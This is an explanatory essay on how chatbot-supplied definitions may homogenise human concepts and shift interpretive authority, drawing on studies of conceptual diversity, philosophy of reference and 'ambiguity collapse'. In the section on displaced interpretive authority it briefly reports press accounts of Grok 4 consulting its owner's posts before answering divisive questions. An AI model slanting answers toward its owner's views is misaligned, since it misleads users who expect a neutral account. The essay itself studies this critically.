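# AI tools and human concepts: the risks of homogenised thinking and of deferring to machine-made definitions

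## Concepts, definitions and the AI tools that now supply them

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are based on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to continue it. People use chatbots to draft letters and look up facts, but also to define words and choose categories. Someone might ask what "privacy" means, which categories fit a set of interviews, or whether a trampoline counts as "landscaping". The answer supplies part of the concept that person goes on to use.

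Philosophers, psychologists, computer scientists and lawyers have begun to study the effects of this habit. They worry that people's concepts may grow more alike, that people may come to depend on a model's way of posing a question, and that models and the companies that make them may replace people and institutions as the final authority on meaning.

### One word, several concepts

Suppose a person asks a chatbot what "privacy" means and is told only that it is control over information about oneself. *Repacking 'Privacy' for a Networked World* describes this as perhaps the most common-sense understanding in the literature and traces it to the legal scholar Alan Westin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers rival accounts that tie privacy to human dignity or to intimacy. Nissenbaum (2007) proposes contextual integrity, a framework for evaluating a flow of information by the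 social rules of its setting, but does not claim that it fully defines privacy. The legal scholar Daniel Solove says the word covers several notions, including freedom from surveillance, solitude at home and the protection of one's reputation, and calls privacy a "concept in disarray" (quoted in *Social aspects of privacy in technologically assisted dementia care*).

These accounts of privacy disagree about particular cases, such as that of an employer who logs every keystroke of employees who have freely signed a consent form. If privacy is control over information, the employees exercised it when they signed, but if it is freedom from surveillance, they have lost it. On Nissenbaum's approach, much depends on who receives the log, because a supervisor may be an expected reader but a health insurer is not.

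Everyone here uses the same *word*, "privacy". A *concept* is the way a person sorts cases and draws inferences when using the word, so two employees who disagree about the keystroke log may well hold different concepts of privacy. A *definition* is an explicit statement of what the word covers, and it can be a poor match for the concept of the person who gives it. She may recite the control definition and still feel that the logging invades her privacy. *Framing* is the choice of which aspects of a question to put forward and which categories to use. A chatbot that replies to a worried employee with "Did you agree to it?" has framed the matter as one of consent before defining any terms.

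Most people, including specialists, never write down a definition. About 72% of the privacy-related papers sampled for *Repacking 'Privacy' for a Networked World* gave no conception of privacy. Privacy is also a *contested concept*, meaning that people disagree about its proper use and all have reasonable grounds. *A critique of current approaches to privacy in machine learning* finds this disagreement within disciplines as well as between them. Critics use the term *ambiguity collapse* for what happens when a model gives one reading of such a term and so bypasses the practices by which people would have weighed the others.

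### How far people's concepts differ already

Whether AI narrows the range of human concepts depends on how wide that range was to begin with. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) provide the best available measurement in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*. They gave each of 1,799 people in the United States one target word, either an animal or an American politician. A participant given the word "finch" saw 36 pairs of other animals, such as a whale and a penguin, and chose the animal in each pair that was more similar to a finch. Every pair came up twice, and each time the participant also guessed how many people out of 100 would make the same choice.

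The repetition let the researchers separate real differences from careless clicking. Participants gave the same answer the second time in 88% of cases, whereas two participants picked at random agreed only about half the time.

Marti and colleagues then sorted the participants for each word into groups with similar answers and counted each group as one variant of the concept. Their statistical model does not fix the number of groups in advance. For *n* people in *k* groups of sizes x₁ to x_k, it gives a grouping a starting weight proportional to θᵏ · Γ(x₁) · … · Γ(x_k), with θ set to 1. Since Γ(x) equals (x − 1)! for whole numbers, this weight favours a few large groups over many small ones. The model combines this weight with how well the grouping fits the answers, allowing for as much noise as the 88% figure implies. It therefore favours adding a group only when that group explains answers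 that the existing groups explain badly.

To get from the sample to the population, the researchers borrowed a method by which ecologists estimate how many species they have failed to catch. Its basic form is

S = S_obs + ((n − 1)/n) · f₁²/(2f₂)

where S_obs is the number of groups observed, f₁ the number with a single member and f₂ the number with two. Many singletons suggest many variants still unseen. If 100 people fell into ten groups, four of them singletons and two of them pairs, the formula would give about 14. (The study used a refined version with further terms.)

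With up to 100 people per word, the sorting produced 5 to 13 variants for animals and 9 to 19 for politicians. The population estimates ran from about 5 to 50 depending on the word, and the paper's summary figure is at least ten to thirty variants, even for common nouns. The estimated probability that two people drawn at random share a concept was 14 to 70% for animals and 13 to 33% for politicians. Hardly any participants noticed these differences. They tended to expect about two thirds of others to agree with them, even on answers that almost nobody else gave. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people judged whether adjectives such as "graceful" applied to the same animals and politicians, produced similar counts.

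The counts depend on the questions asked. More questions would probably split the groups further, and the researchers regard their figures as underestimates. They also call their pool of participants relatively homogeneous. Other researchers could use the method to compare people's concepts for the same words before and after some change in their lives. Different variants of a concept do not amount to a disagreement over definitions. According to a University of Michigan summary, people may agree on what a penguin basically is while some think of it as noisy and plump and others as awkward and strange. Nobody in the study judged an abstract noun. The wider spread for politicians makes it plausible that "privacy" varies at least as much as "penguin", but this is a guess.

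*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compares a word to an index into a shared lookup table. The content that the word calls up is private to each person, so two people can talk easily without noticing that they mean different things by it. Someone who hasn't noticed this has little reason to ask a chatbot for a second account of privacy, because she already assumes that most people mean what she means.

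### Proposing, ranking and refining

AI tools now propose definitions or lists of categories, help people rank rival definitions, and help refine the one they prefer. Their appeal is mostly speed and reach. A model can test a definition against hundreds of examples and give a reason each time, while a person working alone can test it against a handful.

*Conceptual engineering using large language models* (Allen, 2023) is a clear example of ranking and refining. Conceptual engineering is the branch of philosophy that designs, evaluates and tries to improve concepts. Allen used two of its standard examples, PLANET and WOMAN. The International Astronomical Union (IAU) redefined PLANET in 2006, and the philosopher Sally Haslanger proposed in 2000 to define WOMAN through social subordination. Allen collected three definitions of each concept. Those of PLANET were the IAU's text of 24 August 2006,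 an earlier IAU text of 16 August and the *Oxford English Dictionary* entry. Those of WOMAN were Haslanger's, the *Oxford English Dictionary*'s and one from Homosaurus, a vocabulary of LGBTQ+ terms.

Allen drew the test cases from Wikidata, a public database edited by volunteers. They included 50 entries labelled as planets and 50 related objects that were not, along with a similar selection of people for the concept WOMAN. GPT-4, then a leading model, received the definition, each entity's name and a short description from Wikipedia. Allen first instructed the model to use only the definition and to write an argument that the entity falls under the concept. In a second prompt, Allen gave it that argument and asked for a single word, "positive" or "negative", with "negative" as the answer if the information was insufficient. Allen then compared the answers with Wikidata's labels.

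GPT-4 agreed closely with Wikidata under every definition. Out of 100 cases, it differed on two under the final IAU definition, three under the earlier text and four under the dictionary entry. For WOMAN, it differed on two under the Homosaurus definition, three under Haslanger's and four under the dictionary's. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.92 to 0.96.

The 18 errors are more instructive than the scores. Allen read the model's argument in each case and blamed the database for 12 of them. Wikidata lists one brown dwarf as a planet, and GPT-4 rejected it under all three definitions. Under the final IAU text, GPT-4 also argued that nothing showed the object orbited the Sun. That requirement is a flaw in the definition, because read literally it excludes every planet of another star. Other errors were the model's own. Applying Haslanger's definition to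 a former governor of an Austrian province, GPT-4 took her high office as a sign that she probably met the clause about subordinate social positions, when it suggests the opposite, and then rejected her for lack of information.

The method works for finding errors in definitions, and Allen could check the arguments it produced. Its ranking of the definitions is much weaker evidence, because only one or two cases in 100 separate them, Allen alone judged where the errors came from, and the whole exercise treats Wikidata's classifications as correct. A definition meant to *change* how people classify things would score worse for departing from Wikidata, even though that is its purpose. No neutral database exists for "privacy", since one compiled by people who think of privacy as control would favour the control definition. Allen also notes evidence that fluent but wrong rationales can mislead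 readers, which matters in a method that relies on people reading them.

*Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, by Rudolph, Shech and Tamir, uses LLMs to examine concepts that people already hold. It distinguishes a concept's definition from its *prototype*, the features that people associate with a typical case. A prototype can be a set of weights, so apples might be 70% red, 25% green and 5% yellow. An LLM assigns probabilities to the next word, so the way it completes "Apples are the colour…" roughly shows the prototype in its training text. The definition of a nurse includes men, but ChatGPT tended to take "she" to mean the nurse in a sentence about a nurse and a doctor, even where the context ruled that out.

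A prototype can be accurate and still be faulty. If a model linked nurses to women 95% of the time, when about 85% of American nurses are women, it would be inaccurate. At 85% it would be accurate, but that figure depends on social arrangements that could change. Even a generalisation that is both accurate and stable can lead to unfair treatment, as when a coach passes over a woman for a basketball team because women are on average shorter than men. Rudolph and colleagues therefore regard the technical work of "de-biasing" a model as a tool for conceptual engineering, which aims to change people's concepts and not merely a machine's output. In the now common method, people write guidelines, human raters use them to rank a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the answers that rank well. Rudolph and colleagues hope that corrected models will improve their users' concepts.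 They support this hope by analogy with studies of media representation, but present no test of it on users of LLMs.

Many of the studies that test such effects rely on *embedding similarity*. A model represents a text as a long list of numbers, called its embedding, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. Texts that occur in similar contexts get arrows that point in similar directions. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if they are unrelated. This makes it easy to compare thousands of answers, but the score measures only how similar the texts are. Two definitions of privacy can share most of their vocabulary and still disagree about the keystroke log. Xie and Alanwar report that embeddings recover the boundaries of human categories but lose fine distinctions that people keep.

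### The worry, and three claims inside it

Rudolph and colleagues see an opportunity in the influence of models on human concepts, while Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) see mainly a danger. Their article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, is the fullest published statement of that danger.

Sourati and colleagues describe a feedback loop. Models are trained to reproduce what is frequent in their data, which overrepresent English-speaking, wealthy and highly educated people. Post-training alignment, which fits a model's answers to preference ratings, reduces variety further. Hundreds of millions of people then consult the same few models, adopt some of their wording and reasoning, and publish text that developers use to train the next models. Books and schools have also spread uniform ideas, but Sourati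 and colleagues argue that a reader has to absorb a framework and adapt it to what she already knows, whereas an LLM delivers the finished reasoning. By making some framings more salient, they write, models "subtly redefine what counts as credible speech, correct perspective, or even good reasoning". They add that a handful of corporations control these models.

The article's concern about lost diversity extends to how people categorise things. It cites research in which Native American children from the Menominee tribe often grouped animals by ecological relationship, such as a shared habitat, while European-American children tended to group them by biological kind. Groups whose members represent a problem differently can outperform groups of the most able individuals, so a society that sorted everything one way might solve fewer problems. The article also grants that diversity has drawbacks,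 since people who share categories coordinate more easily and a standard language can protect speakers of dialects from prejudice. It is an opinion article, and most of its evidence concerns style, attitudes and creative ideas, with little on how people decide which cases a word covers. It also acknowledges that longitudinal studies of sustained AI use are missing.

The worry contains three claims that can be true or false separately.

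*Narrowing* is the claim that people's concepts are growing more alike. It concerns populations, not individuals. Each person who adopts the control account of privacy may think more clearly than before, while the group as a whole loses the other accounts. Aligned models do vary less than people, but this is only indirect evidence of narrowing, because it doesn't show that people adopt the concepts the models supply. Stronger evidence would compare the spread of concepts among people with and without the tool, or in one population over years, with a test such as that of Marti and colleagues. Even a clear fall in conceptual diversity would not show that the change was for the worse, since people also converge when they correct a mistake.

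*Dependence on the model's framing* concerns the individual. The employee who asked about the keystroke log may come to see every privacy question as a question of consent, and may stop looking for other ways to frame it. A natural test is to randomly assign people to models that frame the same question differently, then take the model away and check which categories they use. A comparison group that reads the same framing in an encyclopedia would show whether a chatbot influences people more than other sources do. Dependence can occur without narrowing. If different people's chatbots framed privacy differently, the population's views could stay as varied as before even if everyone depended on a chatbot's framing.

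The claim of a *shift of authority* concerns interpretive authority, the recognised standing to settle what a word means or covers for a group or an institution. Semantic deference, by contrast, means letting someone or something else settle what one's own word means or covers. A thousand employees may copy a chatbot's definition of privacy without giving it any such standing, while a single tribunal that cites the definition as its reason for dismissing a complaint does much to give it that standing. Laboratory experiments can show that people follow a model, but evidence of whether institutions treat its answer as settling a dispute has to come from rulings, policies, research protocols and what happens to people who object. The claim also needs a non-empirical argument for why deferring to a model would be any worse than deferring to experts, as people who cannot tell an elm from a beech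 already do.

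## Arguments about deferring to a machine on what a word means

### How people already defer

People constantly rely on one another for the meaning of words, usually without noticing. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), the philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two were exactly the same. He was still talking about elms when he said "elm", and he would have been wrong to call a beech an elm. Putnam concluded that a word's *extension*, the set of things it applies to, depends partly on something outside the speaker's head, in this case other people who can tell the trees apart.

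He called this arrangement the division of linguistic labour and compared a community to a factory. Some people have the job of wearing gold rings, others sell them, and a few can tell whether a ring is really gold. Everyone who cares about gold needs the word, but most don't need to know the test because they can ask one of those few when in doubt. The community therefore has a way of recognising gold that most of its members lack.

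In *Individualism and the mental* (1979), Tyler Burge made a similar argument about thoughts. In his best-known example, as retold in a review of his collection *Foundations of Mind*, a man asks his doctor whether he has arthritis in his thigh. The doctor replies that arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints, and the man drops the idea and asks what else might be wrong. Burge then imagines the same man, identical in every internal respect, in a community that uses "arthritis" for a wider class of rheumatoid ailments. There, he seems to have no beliefs about arthritis, even though he uses the word. Only the people around him differ, so Burge concludes that the content of a person's beliefs depends partly on how others speak. The philosopher Michael McKinsey questions whether the case shows this. An opponent could also say that the patient has an "arthritis" concept of his own.

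Deferring to experts makes people's concepts more alike only when they use the expert's answer to change how they classify things themselves. Burge's patient does this when he reclassifies his pain, but Putnam could defer to botanists all his life without learning to tell elms from beeches.

Both men have good reasons to defer. An assayer tests the metal itself, and would have given a different verdict if the ring had been brass. The doctor can examine the thigh, explain his answer and consider objections, and other doctors can show that he is mistaken. Experts like these base their judgments on the thing the word names, and other people can question and correct them. A chatbot would need something comparable to take their place.

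### Whether a model's words refer to anything

Some philosophers ask a more basic question, whether the word "elm" in a chatbot's answer refers to elms at all. Sceptics say it doesn't, because a model learns from strings of text and has never had contact with a tree. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply with the example of Luke, a logic student who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The sentence wrongly credits Peano with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, whereas ants that happened to trace the same words in sand would have said nothing about anyone.

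Luke has no substantial true beliefs about Peano, so knowledge can't be what separates him from the ants. Mandelkern and Linzen say he differs because he picked up the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. A model's training text has the same history, so "Peano" may refer to Peano in the model's output too. Whether it does depends on whether the model belongs to the speech community, and perhaps on whether it can have the slight, unreflective intention, which even a child has, to speak as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen leave both questions open.

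Steffen Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that a language model's words can refer to things even if the model intends nothing by them. Koch grants that current models have no mental states and asks only what their words refer to, regardless of anyone's intentions. On this account, training passes on the reference that words already have in the training data. The conclusion covers proper names and "paradigm terms", roughly those that people apply by comparison with sample cases, such as "water".

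Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject this. Someone who says "A bat is stuck in the window" may mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They hold that the speaker's intention decides which, even if everyone around her understands the sentence the other way. They add that borrowing a word from others also requires an intention, citing the philosopher Saul Kripke's remark that a person who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has not borrowed its reference.

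Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models cannot have such intentions, even implicit ones. A model breaks text into numbered pieces called tokens, which often do not match words, and is trained to predict the next token. Nothing in that process marks the numbers as language, since the same kind of network can process protein sequences or brain scans. They add that "bat" gets the same numerical code in both senses. A model does start with the same code for both, but the later layers of a typical LLM adjust it to the surrounding words, so this part of their argument is weaker than the rest.

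To explain why chatbots are still informative, they argue that readers supply an "ersatz meaning" by treating the output as if a competent speaker had written it. For example, a reader who asks whether any mammals can fly and gets a sentence about bats picks the interpretation that makes the answer relevant. If this is right, an employee who defers to a chatbot on the meaning of "privacy" is relying on her own interpretation of text that nobody meant anything by.

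Others dispute the premise that every speaker needs the right intentions to use words meaningfully. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) grants that intentions may have been needed to establish linguistic conventions, but denies that this means every later use of a word needs one. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) turns from the idea that language mirrors the world to Robert Brandom's theory, in which a sentence's meaning comes from the inferences it supports. A model is more likely to count as using words meaningfully on such a theory, since it learns relations between words best.

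In *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), Gary Ostertag argues that the history of the word "water" alone doesn't explain why it refers to water and not to oxygen. People's use of the word goes back to H₂O, but every sample of H₂O also contains oxygen. Deferring to chemists solves this only if people defer to the right uses by the right experts, because chemists don't always mean the same thing by "water". They also ask for a glass of drinking water, and even at work, ordinary water will do for a warm bath that keeps a reaction at a steady temperature, while an experiment that is sensitive to isotopes needs something more exact. Ostertag accepts that language models could refer to things if they had the necessary intentions, or if reference did not require deference, but he doubts that either condition holds.

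### Why reference does not make a model an expert

If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, Luke refers to Peano, but nobody should consult him about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen themselves say that models may be "totally incompetent" about a subject's facts and still refer to the things in it.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports Patrick Butlin's suggestion that a model defers appropriately just by fitting its use of words to the patterns of human usage in its training data. On this view, the model has the layperson's place in Putnam's division of linguistic labour, like Putnam himself, who could not recognise an elm but could talk about elms by deferring to others. Someone who defers to a model about elms is therefore relying on a system whose own use of the word depends, at best, on deference to others.

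A model can be worth consulting even if its outputs are meaningless. People are right to rely on a thermometer, though it means nothing by its reading. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that people gain knowledge from chatbots, but note that this could not be knowledge by testimony, because a model asserts nothing. The debate about reference therefore doesn't settle whether people should defer to a chatbot as an expert. That depends on how well it tracks what words name and how well people can question and correct it.

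*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) distinguishes predicting likely words from tracking facts about the world. Given the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", a model continues with "Neil Armstrong" because that sequence is likely. It would complete a sentence about Frodo's return to the Shire for the same reason, although the Moon landing happened and Frodo's return is fiction. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model's apparent competence as inherited from the people who wrote its training text. Inherited competence can still be valuable, as in Allen's test, where GPT-4 sorted planets from other objects almost exactly as Wikidata does. A chatbot that looks up a laboratory report or examines a photograph of a leaf has evidence beyond its training text. The case for relying on it then depends on how often it has been right, as it would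 for any instrument.

Chatbots are easy to question because they answer follow-ups at any hour. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that a model usually picks each token partly at random, so it can answer the same question inconsistently. Its explanations may also be fluent but wrong, as Allen warns, and they help a layperson only if she can tell good ones from bad ones.

The case for deferring to a machine is weaker when it comes to correction. A doctor who misuses "arthritis" has to answer to colleagues and patients. According to *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, punishing a model for a wrong move in a language game would be meaningless, because models are tools that people use in linguistic practices, not participants in them. Developers can retrain a model, but the company controls that correction, and a user who spots a bad definition lacks the standing a colleague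 would have to insist on a better one.

### Gold, bachelors and privacy

The case for deferring to a model also depends on the kind of word. Putnam (1970), in *Is Semantics Possible?*, distinguished words with explicit definitions, such as "bachelor", from names of *natural kinds*, such as gold and lemons, whose typical features come from an underlying mechanism. Contested concepts such as privacy need separate treatment.

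Evidence about the world can show that a definition of a natural kind is wrong. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid in its lakes is a different compound, which he abbreviated as XYZ. In 1750, nobody on either planet could have told XYZ from water. An English speaker from Earth who called XYZ "water" would still have been mistaken, and later chemists could have shown it. Further investigation may overturn even an expert's verdict.

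A model can give a layperson the chemist's criterion for water in seconds, or the features that separate elm leaves from beech leaves. If the answer is wrong, someone with a leaf or a laboratory can find out. But the model may pass on an outdated account, or one that suits a different purpose, such as the drinking-water sense when the user needs the isotope chemist's. Putnam noted that the division of linguistic labour rests on a division of other labour, because somebody has to test whether a metal is gold. A model that spreads the assayers' knowledge does this arrangement no harm, but if people consulted it instead of training assayers, the community would gradually lose its means of checking what it calls gold.

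The meaning of "bachelor" is a matter of convention, so no experiment could show that some bachelors are married, and a speaker can learn the meaning only by finding out how people use the word. Putnam gives "chair" as an example of a word that involves no experts at all. For words like these, a model has an advantage over any human informant because its developers trained it on far more usage than one person could read. Judges who have asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of a word are counting on this advantage.

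It is difficult to decide whose usage of a conventional word to report. Hattiangadi and Schoubye mention "boot", which can mean the storage space of a car in British English but means footwear in Canadian English. Other differences are less obvious. Marti and colleagues found that people's concepts differ even for common nouns, so a single answer may present one group's habits as everybody's. The most common usage also isn't always correct. If most laypeople spoke of arthritis in the thigh, a simple count would favour Burge's patient over his doctor. To say that the doctor is right, one has to decide that medical usage matters more for this word, which a count can't establish.

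No expert can settle what counts as "privacy" the way an assayer can settle what counts as "gold". Scholars know the rival accounts, and an employee can sensibly defer to them on what contextual integrity implies about the log of her keystrokes. But she can't defer to them on which account to adopt, because they disagree. A model can save her time by listing the accounts and explaining how each applies to the log. If it presents the control account as *the* meaning and she accepts it, she takes a side in a dispute while believing she has looked up a fact. Critics discuss the dangers that follow from this as "ambiguity collapse".

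The meaning of many words depends partly on facts and partly on convention. "Arthritis" names a real condition, but medical convention helps to draw its boundary. "Planet" applies to natural objects, but an official definition determines which ones. Words can also change over time, as "water" did when chemistry produced experts who could test what counts as water. A chatbot may answer questions about all these words in the same confident tone, so the user has to work out whether the answer is a finding, a report of usage or an opinion.

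### When a model's answers re-enter the language

These arguments all concern what a model takes from a community of speakers. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, ask what happens to the community when a model's outputs become part of the community's language. If meaning depends partly on how people speak, as Putnam and Burge held, a technology that supplies some of their sentences can change what words mean. Liapis and Panagopoulos take no side on whether a model's words refer to anything, because their argument depends only on people treating the outputs as meaningful.

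They call the process *recursive semantic normalisation*. A model learns from text that already reflects people's sense of what is correct, and it proposes new wordings. People accept, edit or reject these, and what they keep becomes part of the language that others read. Later models may train on that language, but the process can run without any retraining, unlike model collapse, in which models deteriorate by training on their own output.

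Liapis and Panagopoulos conclude that text generated by models, however much there is, changes the language only if people adopt it and keep using it. They say institutions have more influence than individuals, because wording in a template or style guide lasts. When many people use the same few models, their choices tend to push the language in the same direction, and small effects can add up over time. To measure the change, researchers would have to compare actual usage with a *counterfactual baseline*, the usage that would have developed if nobody had adopted machine-generated text.

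Liapis and Panagopoulos propose three signs that a common wording has become a norm: people correct departures from it, they expect one another to use it, and institutions write it into their documents. They imagine teachers who adopt a model's phrasing for their assessment criteria, reuse it across classes and put it into the official marking scheme. Students who write differently may then lose marks, even if nobody involved knows where the phrasing came from. Once a person uses a machine's wording as her own, others judge it by her credibility, an effect Liapis and Panagopoulos call *provenance laundering*.

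In this example, the model and its makers have influenced what counts as a good answer, even though the model has no interpretive authority. The teachers set and enforce the norm, and Liapis and Panagopoulos explicitly deny that machine outputs have normative authority of their own. Researchers who looked only for people citing or obeying a chatbot would miss the influence of the model and its makers.

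The process also makes it circular to ask a model how people use a word, because the answer may describe usage the model helped create. This matters little for "gold", since a test of the metal does not depend on what anyone says. But usage is the only standard for "bachelor" or "boot", so a false report of how people use either word can become true if it changes how they use it.

An invented example shows how this could happen without any false statement. Suppose 60% of people use a word in sense A and 40% in sense B. A model always answers, correctly, that A is the more common meaning. Each year, a random 5% of the population asks the model and adopts sense A. After *t* years, the share of people who use sense B is

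0.40 × 0.95ᵗ

which comes to about 24% after ten years and 9% after thirty. Every answer was true when the model gave it, and each one made sense A more dominant. If the model instead described both senses and left people's habits alone, the shares would stay at 60 and 40. In this example, the loss of sense B comes from giving a single answer where two were correct. The example ignores everything else that changes a language, including people who resist the advice.

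Conventions have always sustained themselves in a similar way, since people use a word in a certain sense because others do. A usage that began with a chatbot is as real as one that began with a newspaper, and a later report of it is accurate. Dictionaries also influence the usage they record. Liapis and Panagopoulos accept this continuity, but they argue that the combination of features is new. Models produce new wordings at the moment of writing, at great scale, from a few central sources and after a selection process that users can't see. They note that print standardised language through identifiable authorities. A researcher can check whether a quotation is older than a dictionary entry, but nothing in a phrase shows that someone absorbed it from a chatbot.

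The circularity therefore damages evidence about meaning more than meaning itself. A match between a model's answer and current usage no longer shows that the two are independent. Researchers could look at text from before chatbots spread, or compare institutions that adopted them at different times. Liapis and Panagopoulos acknowledge that such comparisons can miss some of the models' influence. If people take from models only the wordings they would have used anyway, the frequencies of those wordings do not change, and only records of where the text came from would reveal the models' part in maintaining them.

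For contested concepts, the circularity could make an open question look settled. If the control account of privacy became the usual one because chatbots kept offering it, people might mistake its popularity for agreement, even though few had weighed it against the alternatives.

So far this is a hypothesis. *Technohybridism* is a conceptual paper and reports no new data. Liapis and Panagopoulos survey the existing evidence and find substantial support for changes in vocabulary. The experiments they find on framing cover only single sessions, and for changes in definitions and distinctions they list the evidence as "None yet". They say the hypothesis would be undermined if, for example, changes stayed confined to vocabulary or appeared equally where people rarely use chatbots. One test they propose is to track definitions in dated institutional documents and see whether wordings that first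 appeared in machine output later became official.

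## Arguments about what is lost when a model settles a contested term

### Disputes that no definition ends

People disagree endlessly about what counts as art, democracy or a Christian life. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that no argument can resolve such disputes, though each side can have respectable reasons and evidence. If the dispute over "privacy" were instead a confusion that a good definition could clear up, little would be lost when chatbots made one account dominant.

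Gallie illustrated this with an imaginary sport in which teams bowl at objects, much as in skittles. One team relies on speed, another on direction, and others on swerve or spin. There are no points or judges. "The champions" are whoever plays the game best, and each team's supporters believe that theirs does. No general principle determines which team is really best, but the supporters' arguments still have force. A brilliant display of fast bowling may give a wavering supporter of another team good reason to switch, while more committed supporters merely admit that their own team must respond.

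Gallie gave seven conditions for such a concept. People use it to credit someone with a valued achievement, the achievement has several parts, people can rank those parts differently, and the achievement can change unpredictably. Fifth, the concept's users know that others contest their use, and they have some grasp of the others' criteria. Democracy meets these five conditions, since it can mean mainly the power to remove a government, equal access to office, or continuous participation by citizens. Sixth, all sides must accept the authority of a common model, such as the long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality. Seventh, it must be plausible that competition between the sides develops that tradition better than agreement would. The last two conditions rule out cases where people merely use one word for two things.

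"Privacy" meets some of these conditions better than others. It is hard to name a single tradition that every party to the dispute accepts, so privacy is a contested concept in a looser sense than Gallie's. Gallie also required people to know that others use the concept differently. Many users of "privacy" do not know this, if they are as unaware of differences as the people Marti and colleagues questioned about animals and politicians. A chatbot that offers only the control account does not tell them about the rival accounts. Gallie valued awareness of rival uses because they can always serve as criticisms of one's own, but he accepted that a contest can do too much harm, for example by splitting people into savage political factions.

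### Ambiguity collapse

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) applies this concern to chatbots. It distinguishes *ambiguity*, where a word has several separate meanings, from *vagueness*, where a single meaning has no sharp boundary. "Harmful" is ambiguous because harm can be physical, emotional or reputational, while "tall" is vague because no exact height makes a person tall. Choosing one meaning often still leaves it vague. For example, an employer who adopts the control account of privacy must still decide whether an employee had control when she signed a consent form for fear of losing her job.

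Gur-Arieh and colleagues say a model collapses ambiguity when it gives only one of a term's legitimate readings and so cuts short the argument about the others. Choosing one sense of a word like "bat" doesn't count when the context makes that sense clearly right. They grant that a model must often choose one reading to be useful, and object only when the choice leads to at least one of nine harms. The harms are grouped by whether they affect the process of interpretation, the output or the wider "ecosystem" of shared language.

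Two of the process risks concern what individuals stop doing. In *deliberative closure*, people no longer compare readings because a model gives them an answer before they start. For instance, researchers who sort interviews into themes normally argue over awkward passages and revise their categories, but they lose the opportunity to do this if a model sorts the passages first. In *pedagogical erosion*, learners lose the skill of interpretation because they no longer struggle with unclear problems. One illustration is a Khan Academy chatbot that, when asked about the green light in *The Great Gatsby*, replied that it represents "my yearning for the past". The example is weakened by the word "my", which suggests that the chatbot was speaking as Gatsby, who might well have a settled view of the light.

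The third process risk is *displacement of interpretive authority*. Judges, legislators, journalists and teachers settle contested terms under their own names, so they have to justify their readings and others can hold them to account. When an institution takes a model's reading instead, Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue, the power to settle the term passes to the companies that design and deploy the model. They point to judges who have asked chatbots about ordinary meaning, and to press reports that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's posts before answering divisive political questions. The Grok reports show how an owner's opinions could influence an answer, but the owner gains interpretive authority only if some group or institution treats the answer as settling the matter.

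### Hidden criteria and value capture

In a model's outputs, *epistemic narrowing* means that users no longer see alternative readings of a term, or cases that fall between categories or outside them all. If an online tax assistant offers only "yes" or "no" for whether an expense is "necessary", a taxpayer won't learn from it that courts disagree about expenses like hers.

In *normative smuggling*, a model replaces the user's criteria with its own and presents the result as neutral. Suppose a manager asks a chatbot which applicant is the most qualified. "Qualified" might mean productive, good with colleagues or able to lead. The model picks a stand-in for these qualities and names an applicant, and the manager may believe she has received an objective assessment. The label "qualified" hides the value judgement. Gur-Arieh and colleagues say "obesity" similarly hides judgements about discipline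 and worth when people treat it as a plain description.

This part of the argument draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of *value capture*, in which people let a simple external measure replace their own richer values. Nguyen's example is the ranking of American law schools. Before the rankings became dominant, applicants typically read about each school's mission, visited campuses and worked out what they wanted from a legal education. Afterwards, they could take "best" to mean highest ranked. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a chatbot's interpretation of a term can replace a person's own values in the same way, because it suits an average user rather than the person who asked.

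The comparison works well for recruitment tools that turn "high-potential leaders" into scores and shortlists, but less well for a single conversation. A ranking captures people's values because they meet the same scale repeatedly and other people use it too. Someone who asks a chatbot what "qualified" means, and gets a different answer the next day, has been given a questionable criterion but has not necessarily adopted it as a value.

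### Effects on a shared language

The remaining four risks arise when many such answers accumulate. *Interpretive lock-in* starts when someone reuses a model's reading in a document, a tool or a dataset. Others then build on it, and the question becomes harder to reopen because routines now depend on the answer. If a model labels thousands of posts as "pro-democratic" or not, its reading of democracy becomes part of the dataset, and later researchers may treat the labels as facts. Similarly, if a translator keeps a model's rendering that removes a phrase's deliberate ambiguity, later editions of the book may repeat it.

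Courts face lock-in too, since precedent binds later judges, but judges can limit it by ruling only on the dispute at hand, avoiding grand theory, or declining to rule until the wider argument has matured. Models don't habitually leave questions for later in this way, although a user can ask them to. Lock-in also happens only if people reuse the answer, so it is a much greater danger in a labelled dataset or a policy template than in a private chat that nobody reads again.

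*Monoculture* means that different systems all resolve a term the same way, perhaps because a few companies build the models that other products use. People may then think the term never had another meaning. *Breakdown of shared meaning* can happen in two opposite ways. Models may give different users different readings of "equality", so that they misunderstand one another, or a model may give a precise meaning to a slogan such as "we are the 99%", which unites people with different grievances because it is vague. *Diminished tolerance for ambiguity* is a gradual loss of the ability to live with an open question. It is supported by analogy with the effects of other tools, such as the finding that heavy users of satellite navigation form weaker spatial memories when they navigate without it.

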